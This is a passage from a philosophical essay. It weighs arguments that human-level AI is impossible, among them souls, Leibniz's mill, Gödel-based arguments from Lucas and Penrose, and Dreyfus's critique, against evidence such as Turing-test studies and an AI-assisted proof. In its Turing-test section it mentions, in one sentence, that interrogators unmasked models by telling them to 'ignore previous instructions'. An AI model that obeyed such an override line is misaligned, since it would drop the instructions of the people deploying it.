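This is an engineering argument for premise 3, and half of it is correct. No machine could hold a separate part for every possible remark, since even with only 100 choices for each word, there would be 10<sup>40</sup> possible 20-word remarks. But a machine does not need a separate part for each remark, just as a cash register does not need one for 3.47 + 2.85. Turing (1950) had the digital computer as an example of a universal instrument made of parts, which Descartes lacked.

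A soul that does the thinking must also affect the body. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how something immaterial could move a physical body, and his answers did not satisfy her. If a soul decides what someone says, at some point a neuron must fire that would not have fired from physical causes alone. Nobody has observed this, although researchers have recorded activity in only tiny areas of living human brains.

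Brain damage is another difficulty for premise 1. A believer in souls can reply that the brain is like a piano, and even a good pianist plays badly on a broken one. The comparison fits a stroke that leaves someone knowing what they want to say but unable to say it. It fits dementia or drunkenness less well, because these impair judgment itself, which the soul is supposed to supply.

### The theological objection

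Turing considered a religious version of the argument, according to which "thinking is a function of man's immortal soul" and God has given souls to people but not to animals or machines, so animals and machines cannot think.

Turing accepted none of this, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. He thought the argument limited God's power. God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, perhaps along with a mutation that gave the elephant a brain good enough to use it. If so, he could also give one to a machine. Engineers who built a suitable machine would not be usurping God's power any more than parents do when they have children.

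Turing's reply attacks premise 2, since a machine with a soul would have X. *God, souls, and Turing* argues that the objection is stronger than Turing and others since have thought. Turing's reply certainly has a gap, because God might be able to give machines souls but never do so, and engineers could do nothing about it.

But then nobody can tell in advance which machines lack souls, so the believer has to wait and see what machines can do. If reasoning requires a soul, a machine's ability to reason well would be evidence that it has one, and if it doesn't, the objection is irrelevant to whether people can build human-level AI.

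### Leibniz's mill and the power to grasp meaning

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz offered the best-known argument for premise 2 in his *Monadology* of 1714. He asked his readers to imagine a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until they could walk into it as into a mill. They would see parts pushing one another, but "we will never find anything to explain a perception", in the translation Duncan uses in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple, without parts.

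Duncan notes that it is unclear how the argument works. On one reading, Leibniz meant that shapes and motions are the wrong kind of thing to explain a thought. On another, he was relying on the unity of a perceiving mind. When someone watches a red ball roll past, one person sees its colour, shape and movement. If one part of a machine registered the colour and another the shape, no part would see the ball. A builder can get some of this unity by connecting both parts to a third whose behaviour depends on both. That would be enough to catch the ball, but perhaps not to have a single experience of it.

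The philosopher James Ross made a more precise argument in 1992, which Edward Feser has since defended. Ross argued that when people add, they are definitely adding and not doing something that merely resembles it, but that the workings of a physical device always fit more than one rule. He drew on Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A calculator that has only ever handled small numbers fits both rules. Inspecting its parts does not settle which rule it follows, because every device eventually breaks down, and nothing physical marks some of its outputs as mistakes. Ross concluded that no purely physical process is definitely addition, so human reasoning cannot be purely physical.

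Many philosophers reply that the same puzzle applies to people, as Kripke himself thought. Even if Ross is right, a calculator still prints 125 when someone enters 68 + 57, and an accountant can rely on it. Whatever the calculator lacks makes no difference to the answer. Ross's argument therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

Present-day defenders of this view often argue from meaning. The neuroscientist Manuel Brenner argued that human intelligence may be simpler than it looks, because small patterns combine into letters, words and whole stories. Mind Matters' *A Neuroscientist on Why We Can Build Human-like Brains* objects that "these patterns only exist because conscious minds recognize them". It argues that stories and meanings come from the people who use language, so "we'd best not confuse the tools with the users". Mind Matters belongs to a centre that promotes what it calls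 the enduring truth of human exceptionalism.

In *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, Smith, Smith and Stocks reject mechanism as a general account of the world and hold that mental phenomena are "sui generis" (in a class of their own). They write that language models "simulate reasoning through sophisticated statistical patterning but do not engage in genuine thought". Part of their evidence is a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up to 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but went wrong after four or five moves in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. Newer models are much more capable than the systems in that study. Such failures could also show at most the limits of one kind of machine, and premise 2 is about all machines.

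### How many experts think no method will work

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 170 people who responded, 17.8%, or about 30, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But when asked for the year by which such a machine would be 50% likely, only seven people (4.1%) chose "never", and only two chose it for a probability of 10%. So most of those 30 people apparently did not think such machines were impossible.

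Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where more people were doubtful. Fifty of 123 people (41%) said machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Only 19 of the 89 people (21%) who answered another question said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. This suggests some people doubted machines for reasons other than the difficulty of explaining the brain. The phrase "every other aspect" may also have made some of them think of feelings.

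*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analysed a much larger survey, which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

According to Fortune (2025), more than three-quarters of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. Smith and colleagues cite this result in their case against human-level AI. But the question was about one method, and a researcher who expects a different method to succeed would have given the same answer.

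These questions don't measure how many experts hold the mystical view. Someone who chose "never" might agree with Penrose, Dreyfus, or Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose arguments don't depend on anything beyond physics. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model the brain mathematically in enough detail.

### Breaking a clever ability into simple ones

Premise 2 is appealing largely because of the thought that if no part of a machine is intelligent, the whole cannot be either. Jerry Fodor answered this in 1968, though he later came to doubt that computation explains the whole mind. He imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following a manual. This explains nothing if the little man is as clever as the person. But the manual can break the job into smaller steps, such as taking the left end of the lace in the left hand, and keep breaking those down until the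 nervous system can do each one without instructions.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, developed the idea in 1978. He replaced the clever little man with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with a team of even stupider ones, until their jobs were so simple that a machine could do them.

The game of Nim is simple enough to explain completely. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the piles contain three, four and five counters, a good player takes two from the pile of three. This looks like foresight, but the player can find the move by writing the size of each pile in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones.

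| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| How many 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player aims to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here only the twos column has an odd number. The pile of three has a 1 in that column, and changing it to 0 turns 011 into 001, so the player reduces the pile to one counter. The opponent's next move will change a single row and make at least one column odd, and the player can always make every column even again. When no counters are left, every column is even, so the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter.

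The ability to win at Nim has now become a chain of simpler abilities:

1. To win, leave every column even after each turn.
2. To do that, find the odd columns. Choose a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and change that pile's digit in every odd column.
3. To find out whether a column is odd, start with the answer "even" and change the answer at each 1.
4. To change the answer, flip a switch.

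A machine made of switches can play a game well even though no switch understands what a game is. In 1940 Westinghouse showed an electrical machine at the New York World's Fair that beat most of the visitors who played it at Nim.

Someone walking around inside an enlarged version of a machine that had foresight would see switches and wires but nothing that looked like foresight. They would be wrong to conclude that the foresight came from somewhere else. Jonas and Kording's simulated microprocessor was something like Leibniz's mill. They could watch every transistor and still not see how the chip ran a game, even though the transistors did all the computing.

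Decomposition therefore undermines an argument for premise 2, but does not prove the premise false. Unlike Nim, most of what people do has no complete mathematical theory. Researchers have traced a few steps inside language models, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but they are not close to breaking down everything the models can do. Someone could still hold that a few human abilities can't be decomposed, but they would have to say which ones, and why the parts of the brain could not produce them together.

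### Vitalism, urea and Lord Kelvin

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue against premise 2 with a historical comparison. Vitalists believed that living things contained a special ingredient that ordinary matter lacked. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without using a living body. Biologists later worked out how muscle fibres slide past one another and how DNA is copied, and found that no special ingredient was needed.

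Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics, wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on", and gave free will and the growth of plants from seeds as examples. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who call intelligence mysterious are repeating his mistake. Kelvin had never seen an image of DNA, just as people today know little about how intelligence works.

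Wöhler's synthesis of urea did not immediately end vitalism. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that some historians think urea played only a small part in vitalism's decline. Wöhler's ingredients came partly from animal materials, so a vitalist could say that the vital ingredient had come with them. Many chemists at the time did not treat his result as a refutation, and some biologists still defended vitalism in the early twentieth century. Kelvin's words appeared in a book in 1894, 66 years after Wöhler's experiment.

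In the same passage, Kelvin correctly said that an animal's body probably does not work as a heat engine. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of their energy into work. To match that, a heat engine at body temperature, about 310 K, would need a hot part at about 413 K (140 °C), which would cook the animal. Kelvin suggested that the body works more like an electric motor with a battery. So he proposed a mechanism for muscle power, even though he thought no mechanism could explain growth or free will.

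Arguments from past successes are limited because a list of solved mysteries leaves out the unsolved ones. The idea of a mechanism has also broadened over time. Descartes wanted to explain nature by bodies pushing on one another, and Leibniz complained that Newton's gravity, which acted across empty space, was occult. Physicists accepted gravity anyway because it followed an exact law. If science one day explains intelligence with something equally new, that could support Leibniz's doubts about explaining it by parts that push on one another. But a new force that followed laws would still count as part of a mechanism in the sense used here, and engineers might learn to use it.

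Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that because the brain produces intelligence, it must be physically possible, and engineers can probably build it eventually. A defender of the soul will deny that the brain produces intelligence. Mind Matters makes a similar complaint about Brenner, who was confident partly because blind evolution had already produced intelligence. Anyone who denies that evolution did so by itself has no reason to share his confidence.

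Sceptics rely on past experience too. Turing thought that when people said a machine could never be kind, fall in love or do something really new, they were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for a single narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. The comparison with vitalism is the stronger argument because it draws on two centuries of biology, a better sample than the machines people had seen by 1950. It makes premise 2 unlikely but does not refute it.

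### Mystery as a fact about what people know

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the fact that nobody can explain intelligence does not make intelligence itself mysterious. They compare it to a coin that someone flips and hides. Other people's ignorance of how the coin landed is a fact about them, not about the coin.

This reply is effective against anyone who concludes that nothing explains intelligence just because nobody has explained it. The version of the view that puts intelligence in a class of its own rests mainly on that inference. But ignorance does not favour the other side either. Everyone knows that a hidden coin shows either heads or tails, whereas part of the question about intelligence is what kinds of answer are possible.

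The coin example also does not show that people will eventually find the explanation. Some mechanisms may be too complicated for anyone to understand. If intelligence is one of them, the mystical view would be right that it cannot be explained, but only because it is too complicated. It would not follow that intelligence cannot be built, since engineers have already trained systems with abilities that nobody can fully explain.

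### Why consciousness is a harder case

David Chalmers, whose argument for copying the brain needs no theory of intelligence, thinks the comparison with vitalism fails for consciousness. In a 1995 paper he distinguished the "easy" problems of the mind from the "hard" one. The easy problems, which may take a century or more to solve, are about what the mind does, such as telling things apart, combining information, reporting on itself and controlling behaviour. To solve them, scientists have to find a mechanism that does these things. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. Smith and colleagues explain it using Chalmers's imaginary "zombies", which behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Explaining all of that behaviour would not explain why people, unlike zombies, have experiences.

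Chalmers argued that vitalists were asking about functions, because they doubted that matter could grow, heal and reproduce. Once biologists found mechanisms that did these things, no one needed a vital spirit to explain them. He argued that consciousness is different because someone can accept a mechanism for every function and still ask why performing those functions feels like anything.

Intelligence, judged by what a system does, is a function like growth and healing. If a machine can plan a journey, prove a theorem and understand a joke, nothing remains to explain about its ability to do so. The comparison with vitalism is therefore much stronger for intelligence than for consciousness, and a person who finds experience deeply mysterious can consistently accept the comparison for intelligence.

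The distinction raises another problem for the mystical view. Suppose X is consciousness, the most plausible candidate for something that mechanisms lack. Premise 3 then means that nothing can do people's intellectual work without being conscious. If zombies are possible, this claim is not a logical truth. It could still be a fact about the world, as Seth allows, but then it needs evidence from what unconscious machines fail to do.

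### Descartes's tests today

Machines can now take a version of Descartes's language test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's three-party format. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which was the person. The systems included three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The interrogators were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and each game lasted up to five minutes. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

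Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some useful background. Others also received a "persona", which told them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. A year later, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added 396 15-minute games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

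| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored 73% overall, so interrogators identified the real person only 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. His forecast came true by a wide margin, but about 25 years late.

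The score does not measure intelligence, though. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, and some people judged it human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that the other party was human. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions.

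Descartes's first test was whether a machine could answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. The machine didn't have to pass for a person, so a model that admits to being a machine may pass his test even though it immediately fails Turing's. Descartes's test no longer separates people from machines. The evidence against him is strong here, because 15 minutes of open conversation contains far more variety than stock phrases could cover.

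Descartes's second test is closer to an open question. Today's models do some work better than most people and fail at other work, a pattern he said would reveal a machine. But he expected the failures because he thought a machine would need a separate arrangement for every action. A language model uses one set of weights for contracts, chemistry and poems, and newer models have kept succeeding at work that earlier ones failed at. A defender of premise 3 needs to identify work that machines will always fail at and explain why.

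### The answer that behaviour is not understanding

Many defenders reply that none of this matters, because a machine can say the right thing without understanding it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet everyone politely assumes that they think.

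He also imagined questioning the machine about its sonnet, as examiners do to find out whether a student understands something or has merely memorised it. The machine says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan in place of "a summer's day", and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these an easy trick if the machine could keep them up.

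John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known attempt to show that giving perfect answers does not require understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since the man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

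A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still not understand a word. Critics say he would then contain a second system that understood Chinese, much as a brain can understand it although none of its neurons does. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years.

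Whether human-level AI can be built does not depend on who is right, because Searle's story supposes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. He denies only that answering this well amounts to understanding. He was not a mystic either. He thought that brains are machines that cause understanding through their biology, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would understand too. He therefore rejected premise 2 as well as premise 3.

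The same applies to Smith and colleagues when they contrast simulated reasoning with genuine thought, unless the difference shows up in performance. If it does, people can test for it, and the machines may improve.

### The answer that machines borrow human thought

The other common answer is that language models are clever only because they learned from an enormous amount of writing by clever people. Before today's models existed, Mind Matters argued that the conventions of language come from earlier minds, and this seems to apply even more strongly to a system trained on what those minds wrote.

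The models depend on human writing, but people also learn most of what they know from others. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. A woman who learned French from her grandmother can still speak it, and premise 3 is about having an ability, not where it came from. AlphaGo Zero is also a counterexample in one small field, since it became better at Go than any person without studying human games.

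A more modest claim, that models mainly recombine what people have written, is harder to dismiss. If it is true, models should do worst where nobody has written the answer. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, and their weak results are some evidence for this. Such evidence could show that today's training falls short of human invention, but not that the missing part is something no mechanism has. The lack of a better learning procedure would explain the results equally well, and researchers can test that by trying one.

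## Arguments that intelligence cannot be computed, without appeal to anything mystical

A person can doubt that a computer will ever match the human mind without believing in a soul or any special mental power. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose based this doubt on a theorem in logic. Hubert Dreyfus based it on the way people handle everyday situations, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith base it on the mathematics of complex systems.

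### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves at least one true statement about whole numbers unprovable.

Gödel first turned statements about formulas into statements about numbers. If 1 stands for "0" and 2 stands for "=", the formula 0 = 0 has the code number 121, and the claim that a formula ends in "0" becomes the claim that its code number ends in 1. His real code was more elaborate, and it let him express "this is a proof of that" as a statement about two numbers.

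With this code he built a sentence of arithmetic, G, that means "system S cannot prove this sentence". Suppose S could prove G. The proof would have a code number, and by doing arithmetic on that number S could also prove that G has a proof. This is the negation of G, so S would prove both and be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since this is what G means, G is true.

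### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued that this theorem separates minds from machines:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Someone could write them all down as rules and axioms, so the truths of arithmetic that the machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
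3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for any other machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, much as each patched predictor in Legg's proof had a new sequence it failed to predict. The engineer could also add a rule that keeps producing Gödel sentences forever. That rule is itself definite and can be written down, so the machine that includes it still has a Gödel sentence.

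Turing had already replied to an argument of this kind in 1950. He said that people often get things wrong too, and that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that if a mind can do even one thing that a given machine cannot, the mind is not that machine, whichever of the two is better.

This claim is much smaller than it first appears. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people "in nearly all respects", and he called the question they fail on "niggling". A machine that could do all of a mathematician's work except recognise its own Gödel sentence would still be human-level AI for any practical purpose. Lucas also allowed that a complicated enough construction might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would then no longer call it a machine.

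### Whether people can know that they are consistent

The usual reply to Lucas's step 3 is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove this if-then statement too. S cannot prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed in a second theorem. The person does better than the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent.

A person may easily know that a simple system is consistent. Most mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it consistent with methods that go beyond it. But a machine with those methods built in could also prove the Gödel sentence of a machine limited to arithmetic. To show that a person is not a machine at all, Lucas has to consider the system that supposedly describes that person's own reasoning. The person would have to know that this reasoning is consistent, which a consistent machine could not prove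 about itself.

People might also be inconsistent. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system can prove G. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, while an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He added that people must assume they are consistent to think.

Neither answer shows that human reasoning is consistent, which Lucas's argument requires. People's beliefs might contain a contradiction that nobody has found, and assuming they are consistent does not make them so. Lucas himself mentioned that the common-sense theory of sets had seemed obvious until it turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that people might use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

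The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that finding a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system well. If a person's reasoning follows a program, that program may be too complicated for anyone to understand. So Lucas's argument could show at most that either no formal system captures human mathematics, or one does but people cannot understand it. Gödel had similarly concluded in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

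People also seem to have blind spots like the machine's. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia gives his example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Other people can see that it is true, but that hardly shows that their minds are of a different kind from his.

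Today's language models do not closely match the machines Lucas described. They follow exact rules when they multiply numbers by their weights, but the sentences they produce are not deductions from axioms, and some are false. Daniel Dennett similarly observed in 1972 that people joke, make slips and talk nonsense instead of uttering one theorem after another. Lucas thought that a machine that corrected its mistakes would still have a Gödel sentence. Even so, nobody could be sure that the sentence was true without knowing that the machine's corrected beliefs were consistent.

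If Lucas's argument were sound, it would apply to every program, whether derived from a theory, copied from a brain or trained on data. The resulting machines would all lack one ability, but this would not prevent them from doing people's ordinary intellectual work.

### Penrose and unknown physics

Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a different one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later one tries to derive a contradiction from the idea that a mathematician could be a program:

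1. Suppose a formal system F captures everything that a mathematician can establish by reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So if she is F, then F is sound, and it stays sound when she adds the statement "I am F". Call the enlarged system F′.
3. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F′ contains all her reasoning plus the supposition she started from, so it should be able to prove whatever she has just worked out. This is a contradiction, so there is no such F.

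David Chalmers thought the second step was the weakest, and argued that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. Another reason to doubt this step is that mathematicians can miss mistakes for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. His readers presumably thought they had checked it well enough, but nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that his argument needs only the truths they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never made clear what "unassailable" means.

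Penrose concludes that physicists have not yet discovered the laws that let the brain do what no computer can. He suspects the brain does this when a quantum system settles from a mixture of possibilities into one definite state, perhaps inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in cells. In FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a recorded conversation from 2024, he still connects consciousness with this process and with physics that is not computable.

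The physicist Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects are hard to sustain in the brain because it is warm and made of floppy material. He added that Penrose himself accepts that neurons fire in a non-quantum way. Chalmers wondered why quantum events in microtubules should produce experience any more than computation does. Without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to expect uncomputable physics in the brain.

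If Penrose were right, all three routes would fail on today's computers, including quantum computers that obey the known laws of physics. But a laboratory might one day build a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Lucas and Penrose based their case on mathematics, which computers have recently become very good at. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember this as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

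The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in the proof a day later. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work, in which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

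The proof is strong evidence against the view that mathematical creativity requires an uncomputable kind of insight, because a program contributed so much to it. Checking a proof is routine, but finding one means choosing useful intermediate results from an enormous number of possibilities, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove this conjecture. Alpöge was involved too, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

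Lucas's logical argument is unaffected. Lean's rules are a formal system, so if they are consistent, they have a Gödel sentence, which nobody can prove within them. The Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be such a sentence, and proving a million more theorems in Lean would not bring anyone closer to proving its Gödel sentence. But Lucas's argument now concerns an ability that mathematicians almost never need, while a program can help with the problems they care about most.

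In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observes that Penrose, in his first book, and Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, disagreed about whether machines could think, but both expected self-reference to be crucial. He notes that engineers then trained today's models without building in self-reference, and that these models can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people. He adds that he and most experts reject Penrose's argument.

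De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, similarly says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is a fair complaint about how much mathematicians have learned, since explaining results is part of their job and Alpöge and Claude have not yet done it. But it does not cast doubt on the result or show that a machine could never write the explanation.

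### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

Dreyfus was more concerned with ordinary life than with proofs. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) explains that Dreyfus's main target was the assumption that people can put all their knowledge into rules that hold in every context. A programmer who writes such rules must also tell the computer when each one applies.

The word "hot" can mean "at a high temperature" or "spicy". To help a program choose between them, a programmer might add a rule that "hot" means "spicy" when the text is about a peppery dish. But someone may warn a guest that a peppery dish is hot because it has just come out of the oven. The programmer then needs another rule for this exception, a further rule for exceptions to that one, and so on. People understand the word without working through such a list, because they already understand the situation.

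Deciding what matters can be as hard as deciding what something means. Suppose a shopper locks their keys in the car. Their goal could be to get the keys, drive the car or just get home quickly. A slightly open window, a wire hanger on the ground or a previous owner who kept a spare key may now matter. Nobody could have listed all the relevant facts beforehand, and the shopper may change their mind about what the problem is while trying to solve it.

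Dreyfus also argued that experts do not simply know more rules than beginners. In a 1986 book with his brother Stuart, he described how a beginner at chess learns that a rook is usually worth more than a bishop, while a grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. He thought this ability came from experience of thousands of positions, and that rules could take a computer only as far as competence. Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion counts against this limit for chess, but chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, unlike everyday problems such as locking one's keys in a car.

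### Papert's reply of 1968

Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus's early papers in a long and rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of two recurring fallacies.

The "superhuman human" fallacy is to demand that machines do more than people can. Dreyfus gave the example of betting on a horse race, where the result might depend on a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. He wrote that a machine that ignored some possible factors would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that people also ignore most of these factors and sometimes do worse than other people, so a machine does not need infinite knowledge to match a person.

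The "unthinkable" fallacy is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of it. Dreyfus had argued that the meaning of each word depends on the others, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied with a pair of equations:

$$x + y = 101 \qquad x - y = 99$$

Each unknown depends on the other, yet adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. A program could treat an ambiguous sentence in a similar way. For "the curry is hot, so let it cool", it could try several combinations of meanings and keep the one that fits best as a whole.

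Papert also imagined a sealed computer that sorts blocks into two piles. Observers who could not see its program would find rough rules for what it does, but they might never find the exact ones, and might even decide that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". His best point is that even if nobody can state rules for how people use a word such as "game", a program might still use the word correctly, because its rules may be about something much smaller than games.

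Papert also described an embarrassing loss for Dreyfus, who had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". While another of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program beat him easily. Dreyfus said he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert asked how evidence about existing programs could then show that AI was already near its limit.

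But Papert was wrong about which approach would work. He thought that AI needed large amounts of explicit knowledge and many more programmers, and he dismissed people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. Symbolic AI, which followed that advice, stalled on everyday common sense, as Dreyfus had predicted. Neural networks, which begin training with random weights, later did much better.

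### What trained networks escape

A neural network can learn when "hot" means "spicy" without a programmer writing a rule for it. Training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts text well, and text about curries and ovens helps to shape them. The computer still follows exact rules, but these are for adding and multiplying numbers. Programmers don't have to foresee each context, so they avoid Dreyfus's endless series of rules. Papert imagined something much like this with his sealed machine.

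Dreyfus thought neural networks suited his view of intelligence, since what they learn is closer to a skill than to a list of facts. According to Brey, he still doubted they would succeed, because they have to select which past experience is relevant to a new situation. Someone who has eaten apples only indoors knows that apples are also edible outdoors, but a network needs some basis for ignoring the change of setting. In 2001, Brey reasoned that to generalise as well as a person, a network would need millions of processing units and a humanlike body and upbringing. He also reported that networks could not yet handle mathematical or logical problems.

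Large language models now have millions of units and no body, and they can do advanced mathematics. They also make many ordinary judgments of relevance. Given a description of the locked car, a model can suggest the spare key, the window or a taxi. It has learned from people's writing what someone in that position usually wants, although it has no need to get home itself.

The rest of Dreyfus's argument concerns bodies and needs. He thought that what matters to people depends on what they are trying to do. A carpenter at work sees a hammer as a tool for driving nails, but may see it as a weapon when a burglar comes in. A machine with no needs has to get its sense of what matters from a user's request, its training or other people's descriptions. Suppose someone has locked their keys in the car and has a spare at home. Fetching the spare is a poor solution if a baby is in the car on a warm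 day. A person standing beside the car would realize this, but a model that knows only about the keys would miss it.

Brey distinguishes the claim that having intelligence requires a body from the claim that developing it does. The first is implausible for abstract thought, since people who lose the use of their limbs can still reason. The second is more plausible for children, who first learn numbers by handling and counting objects. Language models are some evidence against the second claim as a general rule, but they learned from people with bodies and may have picked up the results of bodily experience indirectly.

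A camera or a robot body might fix many of the remaining problems, and developers can train a machine to pursue a goal. It is still uncertain whether a goal supplied by someone else works as well as a need of one's own. If Dreyfus is right, machines should do worst when nobody has specified the goal. METR found that models lag on tasks requiring judgment, which fits this prediction, though such work is also hard to check.

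If Dreyfus's argument about rules is sound, the theory route cannot work by writing down everyday understanding directly. The copying route could still work, because a copied brain would not need such rules, though it might need a real or simulated body, as the virtual flies had. The training route could also still work, though perhaps only for machines that act in the world.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

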